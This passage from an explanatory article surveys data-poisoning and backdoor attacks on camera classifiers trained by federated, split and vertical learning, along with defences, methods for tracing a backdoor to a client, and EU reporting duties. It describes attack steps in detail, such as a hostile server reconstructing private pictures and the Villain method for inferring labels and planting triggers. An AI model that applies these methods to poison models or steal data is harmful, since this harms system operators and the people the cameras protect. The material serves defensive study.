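SafeSplit also prevented every attack in which the attackers knew the server's parameters and trained their clients to keep one of the two scores low. Without a defence, such attacks succeeded up to 62% of the time.

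These are strong results, but the rule ranks versions instead of testing them against a fixed standard. With ten clients, six versions pass each test, so at least four fail even when everyone is honest, and up to eight can. The server doesn't ban a client whose version fails, but the client's training from that session is lost. A camera that sees snow might lose its training this way repeatedly. The method also assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

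The researchers tested five to 20 clients. With 10,000 cameras, the server would have to store 10,000 versions of its layers, about 450 gigabytes for the classifier described above, unless the company kept a shorter history.

*ZORRO* (2025) has each client check its own training for signs of a backdoor and use a zero-knowledge proof to show the others that it ran the check correctly. A malicious client must either reveal itself or refuse to provide the proof, in which case the others can drop it. This method doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest.

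### A server that steers the cameras

In the one-parameter example, the server could return −1 instead of 1. The camera would then raise its parameter to 3.02. It couldn't recompute the gradient to check it, because it doesn't have the server's parameter. *SplitOut* (2023) calls this kind of attack training-hijacking.

*Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) showed how a server can use it to recover the clients' private data. Applied to the cameras, the attack works like this:

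1. The server trains its own substitute for the camera's layers on public pictures, along with a decoder that turns the substitute's output back into pictures.
2. It trains another network, a discriminator, to distinguish the camera's intermediate values from the substitute's.
3. Instead of gradients for recognising intruders, it returns gradients that make the camera's values harder to distinguish from the substitute's.
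4. Once the two kinds of values are similar enough, it runs the decoder on the camera's values and obtains approximate copies of the private pictures.

Keeping the labels on the camera doesn't prevent this attack, because the server can send invented values to the camera's last layers and ignore the gradients that come back. The attack also works on SplitFed, where larger batches of intermediate values may make it more effective.

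The evidence on backdoors planted by the server is mixed. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two methods and found split learning highly resistant to both. Although the server controls most of the network, a trigger in the picture works only if the camera's layers pass on some sign of it. In *IBAS*, Xi and colleagues (2025) got around this by replacing some of the values and labels the client sent with poisoned ones. They report high success rates with four known types of trigger and little harm to the model's normal performance. The 2023 result therefore seems to reflect the two methods tested more than a general property of split learning.

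A client can look for unusual gradients, as *SplitOut* proposes, but this wouldn't help against every hostile server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack called Dullahan that the server carries out after training, without having altered any gradients.

Rieger and colleagues leave hostile servers out of their threat model, partly because the operator is identifiable and has a reputation to lose, while the clients are mostly anonymous. It is reasonable to assume that the security company has no motive to attack the cameras, but someone who hacks its server could still do so.

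### Vertical training step by step

Suppose the security company holds the pictures of each alarm and the guards' labels, while a lock supplier holds the badge records for the same doors. Together they could train a model that uses both. The parties first find out which events they have in common, usually with a cryptographic protocol that hides the rest. For each batch of events, training then proceeds as follows:

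1. The security company, as the party with the labels, announces the event numbers.
2. Each party runs its own features through its own network and sends the output, a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The security company joins the embeddings, feeds them into a final network and compares the answer with the guard's label.
4. It adjusts the final network and returns to each party the gradient for that party's embedding, which the party uses to adjust its own network.

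All parties also have to take part whenever somebody uses the finished model. Some papers call this arrangement vertical split learning, or just split learning.

The lock supplier sees its badge records, the event numbers and its gradients, but not the pictures, the labels or the final network, so it knows much less about the model than a federated client does. But it can send any embedding it likes, both during training and on the night of a break-in. It could put the trigger directly into its embeddings, so the burglar wouldn't need a distinctive jacket.

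The security company sees every embedding and every label but no badge records. It could falsify labels, alter the final network, or return false gradients to steer the supplier's network.

### A backdoor from a party without labels

The lock supplier can't change a label from "intruder" to "harmless", so to plant a backdoor it has to find out which events are already labelled harmless and add its trigger to those.

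Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Villain*, found a way to infer this from the gradients if the attacker knows one event with the target label. Suppose the supplier knows that event 17 was harmless. It sends its honest embedding for event 812 and receives a gradient of length 0.2. The next time event 812 comes up, it sends the embedding of event 17 instead. If the gradient stays near 0.2, the swap hardly raised the error, so event 812 was probably harmless too. If the length jumps to 3, it probably wasn't. In symbols, the attacker assigns the target label when

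‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ θ and ‖g‖ ≤ μ

where g is the first gradient, ĝ is the one after the swap, and θ and μ are thresholds.

The attacker then adds a small pattern of positive and negative numbers to the embeddings of events with the target label. The attacker puts the pattern where the embeddings already vary most, to make it harder to notice, and varies the pattern's strength so that the final network learns it more reliably.

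Bai and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and two financial ones, usually with two parties that each held half the features. They poisoned 1% of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, the attacker guessed 96.1% of labels correctly and the backdoor worked 98.7% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The backdoor's success rate was 98.6% with four parties but fell to 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with 16, where the attacker supplied a much smaller share of the final network's input.

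### A retest with very different results

In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran nine attacks, including Villain, under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10, again with two parties, Villain's success rate was 9.99%, about the rate expected if the trigger had no effect, since the dataset has ten categories.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in set-up, such as the depth of the final network or the training method. The success rate of another attack, BAEVFL, fell from 100% to zero in one pass through the data, then recovered two passes later. A mistake in rebuilding an attack could also produce a chance-level result, although the researchers contacted the original authors when they couldn't reproduce a published figure.

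They also argue that a party without labels wouldn't know the task or the categories, and conclude that no existing attack is feasible under realistic conditions. That may be right for a data supplier that knows nothing about its customer's model. But the lock supplier knows it is helping to train an intruder alarm. One of its employees could set off a false alarm at a customer's site, which would give the supplier the single harmless event that Villain requires.

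At least one attack, BackSplitVFL, was effective in the retest, succeeding between 72% and 100% of the time on all six datasets. It needs several examples with known labels. On satellite images its success rate reached 100%, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 66.8% to 57.2%, which a company might notice.

The retest's most useful finding for defenders is that effective attacks were easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues scored how unusual each embedding looked, then measured how often a poisoned embedding scored as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure approached 100% for attacks with high success rates and was about 60% to 70% for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The attackers hadn't designed their triggers to evade this score, but a better-informed attacker might.

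*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't involve poisoning the training. A party follows the procedure during training and later exploits what its own network has learned about the labels. The company could therefore inspect every training embedding and find nothing wrong.

### Comparing events instead of parties

A defender can compare embeddings across many events, since a picture embedding and a badge embedding from the same event describe different things and have no meaningful median. In *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the server combines the parties' embeddings for each event and transforms the results to exaggerate small differences. It then finds the median of the transformed embeddings and draws a boundary around at least the half nearest to it. The server widens the boundary more when the embeddings vary little, and discards everything outside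 it.

SecureSplit requires most events to be clean, but not most parties, so it can work with only two parties. Dou and colleagues report that it resisted five attacks, including one designed to evade it, on four image datasets. Such tests divide ordinary images artificially between parties. Zhao and colleagues object to this practice, and their own benchmark doesn't include SecureSplit.

The benchmark does include eight other defences. The table shows results for four of them on a vehicle dataset with two parties and three categories. The figures are percentages, averaged over the attacks and target categories:

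| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Correct answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.7 |
| VFLIP | 22.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.5 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| GBD | 81.1 | 37.6 | 32.1 |
| Noise added to gradients | 82.7 | 57.2 | 53.7 |

With three categories, an attack success rate of about 33% is roughly chance level, so GBD removed most of the attacker's control over the answer with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But the model still gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the trigger was present. A burglar might no longer be able to make the alarm classify him as harmless on demand, but the alarm would still often misclassify him.

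Results on other datasets were often worse. On one with 18 categories, VFLIP reduced ordinary accuracy from 62.8% to 0.3%, far below the accuracy of random guessing. According to Zhao and colleagues, all the defences designed for vertical training also rely, explicitly or implicitly, on embeddings known to be clean.

### What a defender can observe

The table compares the three ways of dividing training from the server operator's point of view. The comparison applies when federated clients don't use secure aggregation and split-learning clients take turns training.

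| | Divided by records (federated) | Divided by layers (split) | Divided by features (vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | One update per client and round | Intermediate values for each batch, plus labels or gradients | One embedding per party and event |
| Labels | Hidden | Visible in the plain version, hidden in the U-shaped one | Visible |
| What the defender can compare | Updates that start from the same model | Successive changes to the server's own layers, each from a different start | Many events from one party, or several parties' embeddings for one event |
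| What stays hidden | Records and individual training steps | Pictures and the client's layers | Other parties' features and networks |
| Dropping a suspect | Leave out the update | Go back to an earlier version and lose later training | Rebuild the model without that party's features |

Federated learning gives the defender the best basis for comparing clients. A split-learning server has a more detailed record of each session because it computes every change to its own layers, but it has no second client to compare against that did the same work from the same starting point.

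The defender in vertical training has the labels and can check whether the parties' embeddings for an event agree. If the picture strongly suggests an intruder but the lock supplier's embedding pushes the answer towards "harmless", the company has a reason to look more closely. But the badge records are most useful when they disagree with the picture, for example when an employee in a hood comes in at 3 a.m. with a valid badge, so a filter that removed every disagreement would also remove much of the benefit of training with the lock supplier.

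## Tracing a poisoned model back to its source

Filters for federated, split and vertical training all let some poison through, so a company may learn of a backdoor only when somebody uses it. Suppose the cameras have been running a new model for three weeks when a burglar in a distinctive jacket walks past one of them and no alarm sounds. A guard finds the recording the next morning, and the company wants to know whether someone poisoned the model and, if so, who.

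### From a wrong answer to a responsible party

Attribution has several links, and each needs different evidence. The table assumes, as before, that gateways average their cameras' updates.

| Link | Evidence needed | Who holds it in the camera fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to attack | The recording, and similar pictures with and without the jacket | The camera and the customer |
| Attack to training round | Saved versions of the shared model | The coordinator |
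| Round to client | Individual updates from that round | The gateway, if it kept them |
| Client to device or gateway | Signatures and a register of keys | The company |
| Device to cause (fault, infection or intent) | The camera's pictures, labels, firmware and lens | The customer and the manufacturer |
| Cause to responsible party | Access logs, contracts, payments, the attacker's servers | Several companies and the police |

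In a data centre, the company would hold most of this itself. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes central training as having dataset versions, unified logs and a pipeline that investigators can rerun. Federated systems often have no shared history of the data and updates behind each version of the model.

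The coordinator can investigate the training round on its own by running the burglar's picture through each saved version of the model. If the version from round 200 raises the alarm and the one from round 210 doesn't, the backdoor took hold between those rounds. This works even with secure aggregation, which doesn't hide the shared model. The result can mislead if the attacker poisoned the model gradually, because the model's output changes only after the last small modification takes effect.

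Errors also accumulate along the chain. If investigators are right 90% of the time at each of the six links, and their errors are independent, they get the whole chain right only about 53% of the time.

### Searching the training records

The standard method for central training is Poison Forensics, which Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues published in 2022. It starts from one wrong answer and treats all the training records as suspects. As Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe it, the method then works by elimination:

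1. It groups records that affect the model's parameters in similar ways.
2. It adjusts the model to approximate one that never trained on a particular group, a procedure called unlearning.
3. If the wrong answer doesn't change, it clears that group.
4. It regroups the remaining records and repeats until it can clear no more.

In a data centre, the company might first rule out the pictures of lorries and stairwells, leaving a few hundred pictures of people in the burglar's jacket. An employee could open these and look up which cameras took them.

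The coordinator of the camera fleet can't do this search because it has no pictures. If it asked each camera to search its own, it would have to trust devices that might be the source of the poisoning.

### How FLForensics scores the clients

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method that searches clients' updates to find the malicious clients. The server saves the shared model and every client's update in some of the training rounds.

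Let x be the burglar's picture and y the label the attacker wanted, here "harmless". The loss ℓ(x, y; w) is a number that is small when a model with parameters w confidently gives x the label y. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, shows how the loss changes with each parameter. Multiplying the gradient by a client's update, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives roughly the change in loss that the update would cause. FLForensics reverses the sign, so that a positive score means the client pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and adds up the saved rounds:

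sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ,ᵢ

Here gₜ,ᵢ is client i's update in round t, and αₜ is the step size the server used. The sum covers only the saved rounds in which the client took part.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 1, and the server saved two rounds. In the first, the gradient is (2, −1) and a camera's update is (−2, 1). The products add up to −5, so the camera scores 5. In the second, the gradient is (1, 1) and the update is (−1, −2), which adds 3. The camera's total score is 8. (In the experiments, the server first scaled every update to length 1, so that one very long update couldn't dominate the score.)

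An honest camera can also have a high score. A camera in an office lobby films mostly harmless people, so its honest updates push the model towards calling everyone harmless, including the burglar. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′ᵢ, in the same way for an ordinary input with the same label, which can be a picture made of random pixels. The lobby camera should score high on both inputs, a malicious camera should score high only on the burglar's picture, and most other honest cameras should score high on neither.

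The server then sorts the clients:

1. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using an algorithm called HDBSCAN that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Clients that fit no group become outliers.
2. It keeps the groups whose average first score is positive.
3. For each of these groups, it divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first scores.
4. It computes the same ratio for all these groups combined. This is the threshold.
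5. It flags every group whose ratio is at or below the threshold, and tests the outliers one by one in the same way.

For example, suppose a malicious camera scores (8, 1), the lobby camera scores (7, 9), and each forms its own group. The threshold is (1 + 9)/(8 + 7) = 10/15, or about 0.67. The malicious camera's ratio is 1/8, or about 0.13, and the lobby camera's is 9/7, or about 1.29. FLForensics flags only the malicious camera.

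Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, malicious clients have a smaller gap s′ − s than honest ones. These assumptions include that a malicious update promotes the wrong answer at least as much as any honest one in every saved round, and that the loss changes linearly near the current model. The researchers acknowledge that these may not hold in practice, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

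### Error rates in the experiments

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets. Four of the tests had 100 clients, and the fifth, on pictures of fruit, had 40. In each test, 20% of the clients were malicious. All clients took part in every round, the malicious ones attacked every time, and the server saved data from every tenth round.

The researchers used three attacks. In Scaling, the attacker trains on copies of ordinary examples with a trigger and a false label added. The attacker can also enlarge the resulting update, but the researchers' default setting left this step out. A Little Is Enough uses the same examples but produces updates that are hard to distinguish from honest ones. Edge adds unusual examples with false labels, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers.

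Each cell gives the percentage of honest clients that FLForensics wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of malicious clients it missed:

| Dataset | Scaling | A Little Is Enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3.8 / 0 |
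| ImageNet-Fruits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3.1 / 12.5 |

The second score accounts for much of this accuracy. A version that used only the first score wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 10 to 18 of them, even though Jia and colleagues let it search every client's records.

As with filters, false accusations can outnumber correct ones when attackers are rare. In the Edge test on tweets, 13% of the accused clients were innocent. If only 1% of the cameras were malicious, the same error rates would mean that 79% of the accused cameras were innocent.

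The experiments also never had fewer than 10% malicious clients. Jia and colleagues say that attacks don't work with fewer, but the 2018 experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors with 1%. FLForensics was also less accurate when the data was very uneven, missing 15% of the malicious clients in the most uneven setting tested.

Attackers can also try to evade tracing by attacking less often. When each malicious client attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, FLForensics missed 35% of the malicious clients, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers have to choose between being effective and being hard to trace.

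The tests in which attackers paused at regular intervals are less convincing. FLForensics found all the clients that attacked every second or every fifth round. But the server saved every tenth round, so if both schedules counted from the same round, the clients attacked in every saved round. An attacker who knew the schedule could attack only in the rounds that weren't saved. The company could prevent this by waiting until the cameras have sent their updates for a round, then deciding at random whether to save it.

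### When the wrong answer is an ordinary mistake

FLForensics assumes that the wrong answer came from an attack, but the guards will also report many ordinary mistakes. Even for those, the algorithm flags somebody whenever some group has a positive first score. This is because its threshold is an average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's total first score, and at least one ratio is always at or below the average.

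Suppose every camera is honest, and the two groups with positive scores have (6, 5) and (7, 9). The threshold is 14/13, or about 1.08. The first group's ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83, so FLForensics classifies it as malicious. If there were only one such group, its ratio would equal the threshold, and FLForensics would also classify it as malicious.

In a very similar case from the experiments, the trigger was two by two pixels and the backdoor worked only 0.1% of the time, so the malicious clients had done almost nothing to cause the wrong answer. FLForensics missed all 20 of them and flagged 10 honest clients.

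Jia and colleagues propose a check separate from the main algorithm. If every group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the server treats the wrong answer as an ordinary mistake and flags no devices. In the all-honest example, both ratios are within this range. In the earlier example, the malicious camera's 0.13 is outside it, so the search goes ahead. The check correctly classified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes.

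If only one of 1,000 reported wrong answers came from an attack, the check would let through about 20 ordinary mistakes, and each could lead to a false accusation. The company should therefore confirm the attack in other ways before tracing it. For example, it could photograph several employees with and without the jacket to see whether the jacket alone changes the answer.

The method doesn't work for untargeted attacks, which make the model worse in general. Jia and colleagues found that it couldn't identify the malicious clients behind such an attack from one input the model got wrong, because that input is no different from any other.

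### What the server has to keep

*Beware What You Autocomplete*, a 2026 paper on code-writing models, notes that federated tracing methods typically assume somebody stored the gradients during training. FLForensics needed 15 gigabytes for 150 saved rounds on CIFAR-10. At 6.7 megabytes per update, as in the earlier bandwidth example, saving 50 rounds from all 10,000 cameras would take about 3.4 terabytes. A company can afford that much storage, but the coordinator has to receive each camera's update individually.

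If the gateways average their cameras' updates first, the coordinator can score only the 100 gateway averages. At best, it can trace the poison to a gateway and its 100 cameras. A single camera's poisoned update may be too diluted in the average to make that gateway's score stand out. With secure aggregation, the coordinator receives only a group's sum, so it can trace the poison no further than that group.

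Storing updates also creates a security risk, since attackers who steal them may be able to reconstruct pictures from them. Jia and colleagues point out that someone who controls the server during training could copy the updates anyway. Storing them adds the risk that someone who breaks in later could steal them too.

### Other ways of tracing

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) follows one answer back through the network's neurons. Under plain averaging, each weight in the shared model is an average of the clients' weights, so the method can divide a neuron's result exactly among them. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data have weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for a connection that carries the value 10. The shared weight is 0.5, and the neuron receives 5, of which 1 comes from the first client and 4 from the second. TraceFL multiplies each client's part by the neuron's effect on the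 answer, adds up the results for each client and ranks the clients by their totals.

Gill and colleagues report that TraceFL traced wrong answers to the responsible client with an average accuracy of 99.3% across 18 settings. An earlier method, FedDebug, averaged 32% on the image tasks. But each test had ten clients, exactly one of which had a flipped label. TraceFL converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, so some client always ranks first, even if all of them are honest.

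TraceFL also uses the clients' models from only one round. If a camera plants a backdoor in round 100, every honest camera in round 101 receives it and sends back a model that still contains much of it. A trace at the end of training could therefore identify honest cameras as the source.

UTrace is designed for a different arrangement, in which data owners send their records in hidden form to several servers that train the model together without seeing the records. An earlier method, Camel, unlearns one owner's data at a time and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. Rose and colleagues show that this fails when two owners hold the same poison, because removing either one's data leaves the other's copy in place, so neither owner is identified as the source. UTrace measures how closely the effect of each owner's most relevant records matches the wrong answer. It stores compressed gradients,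 so the owners don't have to keep their data or be available later.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on four datasets and report that it works when poison is rare or spread across several owners. It can't be applied directly to the fleet because the coordinator never receives the pictures, even in hidden form. Rose and colleagues warn that someone might report a misleading wrong answer to incriminate an innocent data owner, and that false accusations can have legal consequences. UTrace assumes that people who report wrong answers are honest.

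Attribution during training avoids some of these difficulties, because the clients' updates are still available. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), drones train a detector for false GPS signals. The coordinator tests each client's update on a small set of examples for each signal feature that a trigger might use, then gives the client a trust weight. In three runs of 12 rounds with ten clients, it flagged all 72 updates from malicious clients and one of the 288 from honest clients. The wrongly flagged client kept some influence. This approach requires a manageable list of possible triggers, which exists for GPS signals but not for triggers that could be anything a person wears.

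### What signed updates and shared logs prove

All these traces end at a client identifier in a database. The signatures used in the gateway spot checks can link that identifier to a device, especially if each camera also signs the round number and a fingerprint of the model it started from. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Signing the round number stops an attacker from resending an old update. Dang and colleagues note that this risk is higher, and anomalies are harder to attribute, when clients train at their own pace instead of in common rounds.

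For tracing, each camera can send the coordinator a signed fingerprint of its update instead of the full update. Each fingerprint takes about 100 bytes, so the fingerprints for the whole fleet take about one megabyte per round, compared with 670 megabytes for the gateway totals. The gateway keeps the full updates, and an investigator can later request one and check it against its fingerprint to see whether anyone has altered it.

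The coordinator can record these fingerprints in a log where each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous entry. Changing the entry for round 200 then changes every later fingerprint. But a coordinator that holds the only copy could recompute the rest of the log, so it has to send the latest fingerprint to outsiders, such as the customers and an auditor, after each round.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
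|---|---|---|
| Signed update | Somebody with the camera's key sent exactly these numbers for this round | Whether the pictures were genuine, and who was using the key |
| Signed fingerprint of the starting model | Which model the camera's software reported receiving | Whether malware falsified the report |
| Chained log with outside copies | Nobody has changed the entries since the copies went out | Whether the entries were true and complete when the coordinator made them |
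| Average recomputed from signed gateway totals | The new model follows from those totals | Whether the totals were honest |

Mohammed and colleagues list similar measures and suggest judging them partly by their overhead, including storage and delay, and by whether investigators could reconstruct an incident from the evidence. For the fleet, reconstruction would require saved models and updates as well as fingerprints.

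### A gateway that frames a camera

Suppose a hostile gateway poisons the total it sends to the coordinator. The coordinator notices and asks for the 100 updates behind that total, and the gateway includes a forged update that appears to come from camera 37. If the cameras don't sign their updates, the coordinator might send a technician to remove an uncompromised camera while the gateway continues to poison its totals.

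With signatures, the gateway can't forge camera 37's update unless it has stolen the camera's key, but it can still send the camera an altered model. The camera then trains normally and signs the strange update that results, so a genuine signature wrongly implicates the camera. The fingerprint of the starting model reveals the tampering because it doesn't match the model the coordinator sent out. If gateways average updates several times between cloud rounds, the log also needs fingerprints of those intermediate models.

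The gateway could also report that a disk failure destroyed the updates. This may be true, so the company should decide in advance how to treat a gateway that can't produce its records. For instance, it could exclude that gateway's totals until someone has inspected the gateway.

### An infected camera and its owner

If malware on a camera sends poisoned updates, even a perfect trace leads to a camera whose owner has done nothing wrong. Malware can also destroy evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), the TV-box backdoor wiped the records of what the user had agreed to. An infected camera's logs therefore can't reliably show whether its owner was responsible.

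An infection doesn't show who was responsible for it either. A Claremont Graduate University (2025) summary of research on the BADBOX 2.0 botnet lists three ways the backdoor reached devices. Some had it when they were sold, some downloaded it from the attackers' server when first switched on, and others got it when users unknowingly installed it with an app from an unofficial store.

The company could buy a new camera of the same model and examine its firmware. If the backdoor is there, the customer didn't install it. If the firmware is clean, the company should also connect the camera to an isolated network and watch what it downloads, since the TV boxes loaded their malicious code only after they were first turned on.

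### A backdoor from the manufacturer

When a manufacturer is responsible, the pattern among the flagged cameras may be more informative than any single trace. Suppose one camera model makes up 30% of the fleet and all ten flagged cameras are that model. If cameras were flagged at random, the chance of this would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten flagged cameras behind one gateway would instead suggest a problem at that site. Either pattern could also have an innocent explanation. For example, the company might install only that camera model outdoors, so its cameras share the same unusual scenes.

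A shared firmware flaw exploited by an outsider would produce the same pattern as a backdoor from the manufacturer. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the training system. Google Threat Intelligence Group held Videostrong responsible for the TV-box backdoor because the backdoor appeared in many models and brands over several years, with dedicated servers and settings that were repeatedly changed to avoid detection. The group considered this inconsistent with a rogue employee or an oversight.

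The evidence was weaker in an earlier case. Jeffrey reports in *Researchers find backdoor in thousands of generic Android set-top boxes* that the security firm Human Security found a backdoor in the firmware of seven unbranded TV boxes. The firm said attackers could have added it between the factory and the resellers. The infected firmware would have looked the same whether the manufacturer or a distributor had installed it, so examining more boxes might not have identified the culprit.

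### A hostile coordinator that keeps the logs

FLForensics assumes an honest server. A hostile server could plant a backdoor in the model, run the trace on invented updates and publish a result that blames a customer. It could also use genuine updates but choose saved rounds that make the customer look guilty.

Signed gateway totals and a log with outside copies make it much harder for the coordinator to hide a backdoor. An auditor can average the 100 totals for any round and compare the result with the next model. If the coordinator added a backdoor after averaging, the average won't match that model. This check needs only 670 megabytes of data per round and none of the cameras' pictures. With secure aggregation, the auditor needs a cryptographic proof that the published sum is correct.

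The coordinator might also send different models to different customers, which Mohammed and colleagues call model forking. Each customer would have a valid signature on the model it received, and each customer's log could be internally consistent. Customers can detect the fraud only if they compare fingerprints with one another or with an independent party. A coordinator that leaves an honest camera's update out of the log is harder to catch. The camera needs a signed receipt to show that its update arrived.

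### Repairing the model

While it investigates, the company can restore the alarms by putting last month's model back on the cameras, provided that the old model recognises the burglar in his jacket. The cameras would lose a month's improvements.

Subtracting a malicious camera's updates from the finished model doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because honest clients based their later updates on the altered model. Retraining from scratch without the flagged clients is the most thorough remedy. Jia and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 after one of the less accurate traces, which missed two of the 20 malicious clients in the Edge attack. Ordinary accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%, and the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%.

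Retraining repeats hundreds of rounds on all the remaining cameras. FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and colleagues published in 2023, moves most of this work to the server. The server replays the training without the flagged clients and estimates the updates the others would have sent, by correcting their stored updates for the difference between the old model and the rebuilt one. Because the estimates drift, the server occasionally requests exact updates from the clients. FedRecover needs stored updates from every round instead of every tenth, which comes to about 34 terabytes for 500 rounds of the full fleet.

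Both methods depend on an accurate trace. If the trace identifies only a gateway, the company has to leave out up to 99 uncompromised cameras along with the compromised one. The model loses the scenes from any wrongly flagged cameras, so the company should test the new model on each type of site as well as on the burglar's jacket. It also has to fix the compromised cameras before they rejoin training, or replace them, because the same malware could otherwise poison the new model.

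### Duties to record and report in the EU

European law can require manufacturers to report a security problem long before they finish investigating it. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital components, including security cameras. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

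A backdoor that makes cameras ignore a burglar would probably count as a severe incident, since the definition includes damage to a product's ability to protect important functions. In the early warning for a severe incident, the manufacturer must state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The final report, due a month after the fuller notification, must describe the type of threat or the probable root cause. The manufacturer therefore has to investigate the cause, but the Act doesn't require it to name the attacker. These duties fall on the security company if it sells the cameras under its own name.

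The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also take measures against data and model poisoning and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A model that identifies people by their faces could be high-risk, but one that only detects people may not be.

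The logging rule doesn't cover individual training updates, so a company could follow it and still be unable to trace a backdoor to a camera. Keeping every update for years might also conflict with privacy law. Rose and colleagues note that such laws may require data owners to delete sensitive data after training, which is one reason UTrace stores compressed gradients. The company could keep the signed fingerprints for years and delete the updates after a fixed period. If a burglar first used the jacket after the updates were deleted, the fingerprints would show which cameras had taken part in each round, but FLForensics would have no updates to score.
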